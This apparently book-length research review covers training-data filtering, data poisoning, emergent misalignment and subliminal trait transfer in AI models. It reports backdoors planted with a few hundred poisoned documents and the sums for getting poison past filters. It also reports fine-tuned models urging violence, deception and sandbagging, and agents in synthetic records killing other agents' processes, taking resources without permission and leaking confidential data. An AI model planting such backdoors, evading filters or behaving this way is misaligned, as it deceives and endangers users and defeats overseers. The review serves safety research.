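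The filter had two stages. The first searched each training document for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on the unwanted topics. Documents with at least two of those terms went on to the second stage, where a small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, separated text that was really about those topics from ordinary biology. The word search took little computation and cleared more than 90% of the documents, so the classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

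O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the strong filter, they left out the classifier and deleted every document that the word search had caught. This removed 8.42% of the documents in pretraining, the long first phase of training, and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with more specialised text. The weak filter was the same in pretraining but used both the word search and the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of the documents. The 8.42% therefore reflects a crude keyword rule, and many of the deleted documents must have been harmless.

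The filtered models lost most of the targeted knowledge. When they rated each answer on its own, they did no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. Multiple-choice scores are hard to interpret because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original four-option questions right. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. The filtered models showed no overall loss on tests of common sense, reading and subjects other than biology.

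O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attack by fine-tuning each model on the same 24,453 documents for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout. The researchers estimate that this is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best methods applied after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

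Still, the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run it could run it for longer. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training documents, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. The test also favours the filter somewhat, because the filter's key terms came from the same document collection the attacker used. An attacker with documents on a related topic might find material the keyword list missed.

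A more basic limit is that filtering does not stop a model from using information supplied with a question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstracts. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read, and a model connected to a search engine can look up facts. Circuit breaking did block this route, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues see one advantage in this, which is that a company that keeps its model on its own servers could give vetted researchers a database of the sensitive material and withhold it from everyone else.

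Changes to the training process can make filtering harder to undo. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the pretraining data and also suppressed medical knowledge with gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training step to make the model worse at predicting chosen text. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical articles to bring this model up to the level of an unfiltered one as they needed for a model that had only been filtered. A data audit would find the same filtered corpus for both models.

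### Unsafe images and the floor at zero

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, ran a similar experiment on a model that turns text into images. An automatic classifier marked 1.2% of the 7.94 million images in their base collection as unsafe because they showed violence, nudity, self-harm or similar content. They removed all of those images for one version of the model and added duplicates of them for others. Every version had the same architecture, settings and number of training steps. They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, including 9,000 meant to elicit unsafe images.

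| Unsafe share of training images | Size of training set | Unsafe share of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.85 million | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 7.94 million | 20.6% |
| 5% | 8.24 million | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 8.64 million | 26.4% |
| 1.2% | 1 million | 21.5% |
| 9.6% | 1 million | 26.2% |

Cleaner data made the model safer, and it scored no worse on standard measures of image quality. The training sets in the second and last rows contain the same 96,000 unsafe images, mixed with different numbers of safe ones, so the proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. Friedrich and colleagues repeated the experiment at three of the proportions with a different random seed, and the results were within 0.4 percentage points of the originals. These results are strong evidence that cleaner data causes models to be safer, at least for one family of models.

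However, removing every flagged image from the original collection reduced unsafe outputs by only about a fifth. It made no measurable difference to ordinary users, since all versions produced about 1% unsafe images on the 1,000 innocent prompts.

It is harder to explain why the model still produces unsafe images when none of its training images are flagged. The classifier may have missed some unsafe images, so Friedrich and colleagues kept only those that four separate classifiers all labelled safe. This discarded another 14.7% of the collection but lowered the rate of unsafe outputs only to 13.6%. Because their base images had been generated by other image models, they also trained on filtered photographs and other real images from the web, and the rate rose to 23.1%. Replacing the component that interprets the prompt with one trained to ignore unsafe meanings lowered the rate to 9.6%,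 a larger improvement than removing the flagged images had brought. The exact rate depends on which classifier judges the outputs, and the four classifiers gave figures between about 9% and 19% for the cleanest model.

Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the model assembles unsafe images from individually safe parts. They inferred this by ruling out alternatives, but there is direct evidence that image models can combine concepts this way. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, study how to stop models from generating images of child abuse. The law forbids them to produce such material, so they used a harmless substitute. They trained models on pictures of blond people and pictures of people with glasses, with no picture showing both, and the models could generate blond people with glasses. They found that this required a minimum number of training examples, which gives partial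 cleaning some chance of working. But they also cite an experiment by Cretu and colleagues in which a model could still draw children wearing glasses after the researchers had removed 94% of the images of children.

Later training can also reduce the benefit of filtering. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all their models on a small set of attractive photographs that all four classifiers rated entirely safe. Unsafe outputs from the cleanest model rose by 8.7 percentage points, from 16.6% to 25.3%, more than for any other model trained on about eight million images. It remained the safest of them, but by a smaller margin. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning made the model better at drawing in general, including at drawing unsafe images. Harmless fine-tuning did not have this effect on the filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance*. The reason may be that ordinary photographs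 contain most of what a model needs to draw unsafe images, while Wikipedia articles generally contain very little specialised virology.

### Filtering by forecast

These filters look for content that someone has already identified as unwanted. Fine-tuning can also make a model misbehave in ways that a reader of the data would not expect, as when the hospital's model began to play down symptoms. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such changes before training. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and used multiple-choice tests to record which of 16 failures became noticeably more common. The failures include forms of misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users want) such as flattery, deception and deliberate underperformance.

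In Chen and colleagues' forecasting system, one language model reads the dataset and reports on its bad patterns, and another scores how strongly the data push towards each failure. A simple statistical formula combines these scores with how often each failure occurred in earlier training runs and how prone the target model already was to it. On stronger models and new datasets that it had not seen, the system achieved an AUROC of 0.801 (0.774 to 0.827 within one standard error). This means that, given one case in which a failure emerged and one in which it did not, the system would rate the first as riskier about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Repeating the test with other random divisions of models and datasets gave scores from 0.71 to 0.90. Leading language models that predicted failures after only reading a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

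They then used the forecasts to clean 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset that had already passed OpenAI's moderation filter. A classifier given the forecasts removed 244 conversations. The table compares this filter with deleting 244 conversations at random. It shows how many percentage points fine-tuning added to the rate of misaligned answers in the multiple-choice tests.

| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Random deletion |
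|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

On GPT-4.1, random deletion worked better than forecast-based filtering, and Chen and colleagues have no tested explanation. Only the reduction for Qwen3.5-4B is clearly larger than about half a point, a shift they consider too small to matter for behaviour. They also had another model hold 1,500 long conversations with each version of GPT-4.1, and a judge rated how concerning GPT-4.1's behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 2.82, the version trained on unfiltered data 2.95, and the version with forecast-based filtering 2.91. The difference of 0.04 between the last two is indistinguishable from zero.

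Part of the trouble is that UltraChat contained little to remove. When Chen and colleagues replaced a tenth of it with flattering business advice, forecast-based filtering reduced the added misalignment by 26% on one model and 59% on another. The forecasts identify dangerous datasets fairly well, and a developer could already use them to decide which datasets to examine more closely. They are much less reliable for choosing which rows to delete. In a test with known bad rows, the classifier found only about a fifth of the examples of deliberate underperformance, even when it used the forecasts.

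### Knowledge and tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues noted that two other studies from 2025 had less success with filtering. Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues had filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, and after safety training their filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. Both groups suggested that a model may need to see bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues proposed a narrower explanation. In their view, precise knowledge, such as a laboratory method, comes from a few documents, so removing them leaves a gap that is hard to fill. A tendency such as rudeness, or willingness to help with anything, doesn't depend on such knowledge, so a model can pick it up almost anywhere.

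The explanation is plausible and fits Kalai and Vempala's account of arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can learn only from documents that state them. A model can learn to be rude without any particular document. Researchers have even transferred traits between models through data they had filtered to remove visible signs of those traits.

The pattern is less firmly established than the number of publications mentioning it suggests, because they mostly restate the same evidence. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) states it as the lesson of current work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says more cautiously that filtering may work better against complex harmful behaviour than against simple kinds such as offensive text, and it cites a single study for each side of the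 comparison. *Deep Ignorance* and *Open Technical Problems* share their first two authors, O'Brien and Casper, and Casper also belonged to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report*.

Casper and colleagues report two cases that seem not to fit the theory. Filtering was ineffective when OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss, its open-weight model, and it did not produce durable safeguards against some narrow scientific topics. The second case might fit after all, if a model that knows the surrounding field can easily learn or infer one missing part of it. Whether filtering works would then depend on how much related material remains in the data, and "knowledge" would be too broad a term for what it can remove.

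Two of the experiments above offer partly independent support. In *No Safe Dose*, nudity and sexual content rose clearly with the share of unsafe training images, while hate and self-harm showed no significant relation to it. The appearance of a naked body is specific visual knowledge, whereas whether a scene humiliates someone depends on context. But filtering came nowhere near eliminating unsafe images overall, so even specific content isn't always easy to remove. The weak results of forecast-based filtering also fit, since flattery and deception are tendencies, but the clean data contained too little misalignment for this to be strong evidence.

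The studies also differ in their models, filters and attacks. A better test would train the same model on two copies of its data, one with a field of knowledge removed and the other with a tendency removed, using equally accurate filters and giving the attacker the same resources against both. The existing studies give good evidence that filtering can remove a broad and distinctive field of knowledge from a fairly small model. The evidence that it cannot do much about tendencies is more tentative, because poor filters could have produced the same failures.

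### From small models to frontier models

The language models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and weak even for their time. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once a model could answer half of the WMDP-Bio questions, and used the rest of their compute to train versions on filtered data. This was sensible, because two models that differ only in their data give much better evidence of cause than one large model with a secret training set. But we can't tell from such small models how large the effect would be in a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day.

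The available evidence on model size is fairly encouraging. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) covers models trained on protein sequences, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins and their close relatives from the training data reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models, and restoring that performance also took more resources as the models grew. Filtering did not reduce performance on other proteins in models with 35 million parameters or more. Glarou and Jaggi likewise found that the trade-off between resistance to fine-tuning and retained knowledge improved with size. Friedrich and colleagues tripled the size of their image model and saw almost no change in either the benefit of filtering or the floor.

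These trends have been measured only up to a few billion parameters, and there are reasons to doubt that they continue. Casper and colleagues note that larger models may learn more from each example, so a few missed documents could do more damage. Larger models are also better at inferring things that no single document states. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can hardly be sure they have found every harmful passage in datasets this large. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that some of those passages sit inside otherwise useful documents, which is one reason to remove individual tokens and keep the rest. Some unwanted skills also overlap almost completely with wanted ones. A model that can find security flaws to fix them can also find them to exploit them, and no one has shown how to filter out only the second use.

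Filtering the training data doesn't stop a model from using information in text it is given later. This limit probably matters more for frontier models, since people routinely connect them to search tools and they are good at using long documents. O'Brien and colleagues answer that a person could search for the same information without the model. This is true of simple facts, but a capable model may help a good deal by explaining and combining what it finds.

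Most frontier laboratories already use some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. But in 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed public statements by several developers and found that none gave precise details of what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the failure on gpt-oss occurred because filtering stops working in a larger model or because that particular filter was poor.

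## Experiments in which acceptable-looking data causes harm

In several recent experiments, models behaved badly after researchers trained them on data that would pass an ordinary inspection. In some, almost all of the data was harmless, and in others nothing in it looked related to the harm. The most important question for data governance is whether a careful inspector could have predicted the behaviour by reading the data before training.

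### A few hundred documents in a billion

Inspecting the data seems most likely to catch data poisoning, because the harmful examples are in the data. Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a large model that would be an enormous amount of text, so the attack seemed to get harder as models grew. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and datasets grew.

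The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The largest model therefore saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random, and each combination was run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

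Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tested, while 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers measured success by the increase in perplexity, which is roughly how surprising a text is to a language model. An increase of 50 is enough for a reader to notice that the text has degraded, and the backdoor's trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. In fine-tuning, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Success again depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

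This does not establish that 250 documents could plant a dangerous backdoor in a frontier model. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a very simple behaviour, because they could measure it during pretraining. They leave open whether more complicated behaviour, such as a harmful action in particular circumstances, would take more examples. They also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, with a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says the finding concerns simple backdoors and low-stakes behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on backdoors, take it to suggest that a few samples can poison language models of any size, but the largest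 model tested had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens.

The evidence is mixed on whether backdoors and biases survive later training better in larger models. Souly and colleagues cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, though the researchers had not inserted them during pretraining. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for bias caused by text injected into public discussions to make models favour one of two entities. After training to follow instructions, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. All three models are tiny by current standards. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that earlier studies of poisoned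 pretraining data looked only at what chat models write. An agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks, could do more damage with a backdoor, but it also goes through more training in which the backdoor might disappear.

Suppose a dataset contains a billion clean documents and 250 poisoned ones. An inspector who reads 10,000 documents chosen at random has a 0.25% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Banerjee and Aarne point out that this kind of sampling gets less effective as datasets grow.

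Even when an automatic filter is very accurate, nearly every document it flags is clean, because poisoned documents are so rare. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the clean ones. It then flags about 248 poisoned documents and a million clean ones, so only about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned. At a minute per document, checking them all would take one person more than eight years of full-time work.

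However, a developer could delete all the flagged documents without reading them. This would remove 0.1% of the clean data, far less than the 8% that O'Brien and colleagues' keyword filter removed. It would also leave only two or three poisoned documents, and Souly and colleagues found that a hundred were too few for the attack to work. The low base rate therefore does not make the attack hard to stop, though it does make it hard to establish that an attack took place or who was behind it.

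The 99% assumption is doubtful. A filter could plausibly catch gibberish, but an attacker who knows how the filter works can write documents that get past it. Souly and colleagues also cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned its response to a secret prompt that never appeared in the training text. Even a mediocre filter forces the attacker to plant more documents. If 250 documents must get through and the filter catches a share c, the attacker must plant 250/(1 − c), which is 500 documents at 50% and 25,000 at 99%. Planting that many may still be feasible, because Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

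### Insecure code and the request that came with it

An inspector who found one of these poisoned documents could guess its purpose from the strange phrase followed by nonsense. The data that Jan Betley and colleagues used in 2025 would be much harder to recognize as harmful. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. When the researchers asked about subjects unrelated to programming, the model told some users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated the eradication of humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. A version trained on secure code did not behave this way.

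A more informative control in the same study kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. The resulting model did not become broadly misaligned. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a later check in which this model wrote insecure code about as often as the one trained on the original examples. The two models' wider behaviour differed because of what the requests implied about the answer, which deceived the user in the original data but gave the user what they asked for in the teaching version.

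A security scanner that checked only the code would therefore give both datasets the same score. An inspector who also read the requests would notice the deception and might expect the trained model to hide flaws in its code, but few would have predicted that it would talk about exterminating people. *Inoculation Prompting* found that the model trained on the teaching version also gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time when given a standing instruction that mentioned teaching a cybersecurity class.

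The effect is less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters. They trained each open model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, then had it complete 240 sentences. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, wrote "end the friendship", while the insecure-code version described threatening the person with a gun. Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, and Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned only if its insecure-code version did significantly worse than its secure-code version. The comparison is needed because almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training a little.

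GPT-4o showed the effect again. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both runs. Three others showed it in one. These models were trained on insecure code, and other data can have stronger effects. Schreiber and Goldstein cite experiments by Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, gave no misaligned answers after training on insecure code but gave them about 42% of the time after training on harmful medical advice.

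Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during training, which lasted about 40 steps. By step 8, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the insecure-coding skill in one run and all of it in the other, with no significant misalignment yet. Across the seven runs that showed the effect, the last safe copy had learned 93% of the task on average, and 75% in the worst run. The training data were the same before and after that point. Nobody could have predicted from the data alone whether the model would become misaligned, because that also depended on how long it was trained.

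*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives reason not to rely too heavily on early stopping. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice and found that misalignment grew steadily as the model fitted its training data more closely. None of the learning schedules they tried gave a markedly better trade-off between fit and misalignment. This may be compatible with the DeepSeek-V3.1 result, since a model can go on fitting the wording of its examples after it has mastered the task, but it suggests that the safe interval is not always as clear as it was there.

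The other reason is that a model can pass the tests and still be misaligned. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. The repaired model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a coding instruction preceded the questions, making them resemble the original training data, substantial misalignment returned on two of the eight. Schreiber and Goldstein tried hostile prompts on their own early-stopped models. DeepSeek-V3.1 resisted them about as well as its secure-code version did, but Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned model.

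Zhang and colleagues also tested a dataset that looks even more acceptable: the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions on a public forum. They compared models fine-tuned on these answers with models fine-tuned on the most downvoted ones. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. The effect of the upvoted answers could be the mild erosion that comes with almost any fine-tuning, which Schreiber and Goldstein's comparison with secure code was designed to account for. Even so, human approval of each answer did not guarantee a harmless dataset.

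### How much misalignment there is to explain

The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and colleagues had picked their eight main questions after the fact because the answers were interesting. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on those questions and about 6% of the time on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

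Domingues and colleagues built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, flattery, discrimination and dangerous advice. They applied it to eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and left out any test item on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r)

where r is the rate of bad answers before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards. A Δ of 0 means no change, and 1 means that every answer is now bad. If a model deceived in 60% of cases before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards, Δ would be 0.5. This makes behaviours with different starting rates comparable, though it can also make a modest rise look large where the starting rate was already high, as it was for deception.

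The average shift across the eight behaviours and all the datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Part of Ministral-3-14B's shift may reflect general damage, because that model also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, which is a weakness given how often Schreiber and Goldstein's results differed between runs.

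The original eight questions measured the overall amount of misalignment fairly well but often failed to identify the kind. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions, yet the larger test found a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. A developer who relied on the eight questions would have approved models that had become worse.

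Schreiber and Goldstein found more misalignment in larger models, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and misalignment. The second study could not test the consistent effect in the first, which appeared only above 200 billion parameters, because its largest model has 70 billion. Its results do show that smaller models can become misaligned when the training data are something other than insecure code. Models have also become misaligned without bad advice in the data, after training that rewarded them for exploiting flaws in a scoring rule.

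### Traits that pass through numbers

Unlike insecure code, the training data in another 2025 experiment had no visible fault. Alex Cloud and colleagues told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They filtered the answers to remove any reference to the trait, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining sequences. The student had never seen the instruction about owls, but it chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. A misaligned teacher also passed on its misalignment, even after they had removed numbers with negative associations.

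An inspector would see lists of three-digit numbers. The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student start from the same model, and an inspector can't tell from the lists whether they do.

A model with two parameters, a and b, shows how this can happen. Suppose its answer to a number question is a + b and its preference for owls is b, with both parameters starting at zero. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises b to 1, which also changes its number answer from 0 to 1. The student starts at zero and is trained to give the number answer 1. Ordinary training raises both parameters equally, so it ends with a = b = 0.5. Its preference for owls is now half the teacher's, although it was trained only on the number answer. If a differently built student computed its number answer as a − b, the same training would give it a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, making its preference for owls negative.

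Cloud and colleagues offered a theorem that generalises the example. Write θ₀ for the shared starting parameters, and suppose that acquiring the trait moves the teacher to θ₀ + Δ. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs on the number questions change by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each parameter. The student starts at θ₀ and takes one training step of size η to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. That step is ηJᵀJΔ, and its overlap with the teacher's own change is

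Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

Since a square cannot be negative, the student never moves in the opposite direction from the teacher, and it moves at least partly in the same direction whenever the trait has changed the number outputs. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) shows that this result depends on the shared start. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, so the two matrices no longer combine into a square and the overlap can have either sign.

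*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem's guarantee as a statement about the student's first step near the shared start, which does not imply that later steps stay aligned. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, examined later steps in a small experiment with handwritten digits. The student trained only on teacher outputs that stood for no digit, and the alignment remained weak but positive throughout. The theorem also does not specify how large the effect will be, and it concerns a teacher whose parameters have changed. In the best-known experiment, the owl-loving teacher had the same parameters as the student and differed only in its instructions, so that result needs a further explanation.

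### Faithful paraphrases

Models are rarely trained on random numbers, so Gisler and colleagues tried ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other things, such as microscopes. They kept only paraphrases that a second model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for faithfulness and that contained no words connected with the animal. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases and compared it with a copy trained on paraphrases from a model given no favourite animal.

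They repeated the test for dolphins and eagles with sentences that insulted the animal, including one that described dolphins as vicious bullies. The table shows how many percentage points more often the student named the teacher's favourite.

| Teacher's favourite | Unrelated sentences | Insulting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not significant) | Not tested |
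| Elephant | 2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 | Not tested |

An inspector who read 10,000 insults about dolphins would wrongly predict that a model trained on them would dislike dolphins. Another language model checked the accepted paraphrases and found that the teacher had softened or reversed the insult in fewer than 0.5% of them, so the meaning of the sentences probably did not carry the preference. However, Gisler and colleagues did not have people check the paraphrases, and the effect was strong for only two of the five animals. They tested only one small model and did not test any dangerous traits.

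The teacher's trait does not always predict what the student will acquire. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, recorded which of 30 possible answers, such as 30 colours, became more likely after training with each teacher. In 678 of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could produce a student whose preference for green grew more than its preference for emerald. In most of these cases, the answer that gained most was closely related to the teacher's trait, so the outcome was not random.

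### A direction inside the model

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, give an explanation that also applies when the teacher's parameters are unchanged. A language model processing text computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations can push the model towards some behaviour. Blank and colleagues recorded the average difference between the teacher's activations with and without the instruction to love an animal, and treated this as the teacher's steering vector.

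They then changed the vector directly. When they removed it from the teacher's activations but left the instruction in place, the resulting number sequences transmitted almost none of the preference. The sequences transmitted the preference when they added the vector without the instruction. The student's activations also shifted in nearly the same direction as the vector during training, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. This is strong evidence because they intervened on the proposed cause in both the teacher and the student.

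On this account, the direction that represents a love of cats also influences which numbers the model chooses, in a way specific to that model. The student can imitate the numbers by shifting in the same direction, which also gives it the love of cats. In a different model, the direction for cats affects numbers differently, so the preference does not transfer. Blank and colleagues found that a vector from one model, OLMo, made number sequences from another, Qwen, harder to predict. They could also predict fairly well which animal preferences would transfer by testing whether the corresponding vector steered the original model. An inspector with access to the teacher's activations could therefore learn things that no inspection of the data would show.

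*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a different explanation, treating the teacher as in effect a random network whose biases leave arbitrary but repeatable marks on its output. It cites Cloud and colleagues' finding that shuffling the numbers within each response destroyed the signal. A developer could shuffle random numbers without losing anything useful, but shuffled sentences are useless as training text.

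### The objection from low-rank training

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect belongs to a particular way of fine-tuning. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a popular method that saves memory by leaving each of the model's original weight matrices W₀ unchanged and learning a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, so the correction can act in only r independent directions. The developer chooses the rank r, and α controls the size of the correction.

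Nief and colleagues found that transmission rose and then fell as the rank increased. A preference for cats passed on best at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters in the ordinary way. They suggest that at some ranks the student matches the numbers through a shortcut linked to the trait, and that a student with more freedom can match them without that shortcut. The effect also depended on whether the standing instruction used in training was present during testing. One student named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time before training. After training, it did so 50.4% of the time with the instruction and 12.9% without it.

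Blank and colleagues too saw subliminal learning only with low-rank training. It also needed an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, though such optimisers are standard. The objection is therefore well supported for the small open models that both groups tested, and it makes subliminal learning much less worrying as a risk in pretraining.

The effect can still be harmful. Many organisations adapt models with LoRA because it is cheap. The effect also appears reliably in OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI does not disclose. Cloud and colleagues' theorem does not require low rank, although it allows the effect to be too small to notice. A trait that appears only under a familiar instruction also resembles a backdoor, because a test without that instruction would miss it.

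Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model generated the data and testing that model for unwanted traits, which is ordinary provenance tracking applied to synthetic data. A record that a dataset came from a misaligned copy of the model about to train on it would be a much better warning than anything in the numbers, and filtering for content would add little.

### Agent records with the harmful steps removed

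In the experiments with numbers and paraphrases, the researchers wanted the trait to pass on. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, studied a case closer to a developer's ordinary work, in which someone deletes the harmful actions from a dataset before training. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 synthetic records of an agent at work, each a sequence of tool calls and their results. Some of the steps were harmful. In one record, an agent analysing students' coursework lowered the priority of an unrelated program on the same computer. In others, the agent terminated another agent's process or used resources without permission.

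Dixit made a second dataset by having Gemini delete only the harmful steps. The cleaned version of the coursework record shows an agent that fetches the submissions, analyses the results, identifies common errors, writes a report and replies to the user. A third dataset contained records that were harmless from the start. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on each dataset and ran it 1,000 times in a test scenario where it could leak confidential information.

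| Records used for fine-tuning | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 4.6% |
| A public dataset of tool use | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Containing harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same records with harmful actions deleted | 24.6% |

Deleting the harmful actions made no measurable difference. Dixit concludes that the disposition entered when Gemini wrote the record to include bad behaviour, and is spread throughout it. A comparison with records that were harmless from the start supports this, since leak rates differ by nine percentage points even though neither those records nor the edited ones contain a harmful action. But more than half of the total increase also occurs with Gemini's harmless records, so much of the effect has nothing to do with harmful intent.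 It may come from how Gemini uses tools or from training on this format.

It is also unclear what an inspector could have found. The tool names were all ordinary, but Dixit did not establish whether the disposition is transmitted through the choice of words or the order of the steps, and proposes testing this by replacing the names with random synonyms. Subliminal learning in the strict sense is an unlikely explanation, because Gemini and Llama do not share a starting model. Draganov and colleagues report that traits passed between different models through ordinary text, and Gisler and colleagues note that some associations with the trait survived the filtering in that experiment. If similar associations remained in the agent records, a better inspector might have found them.

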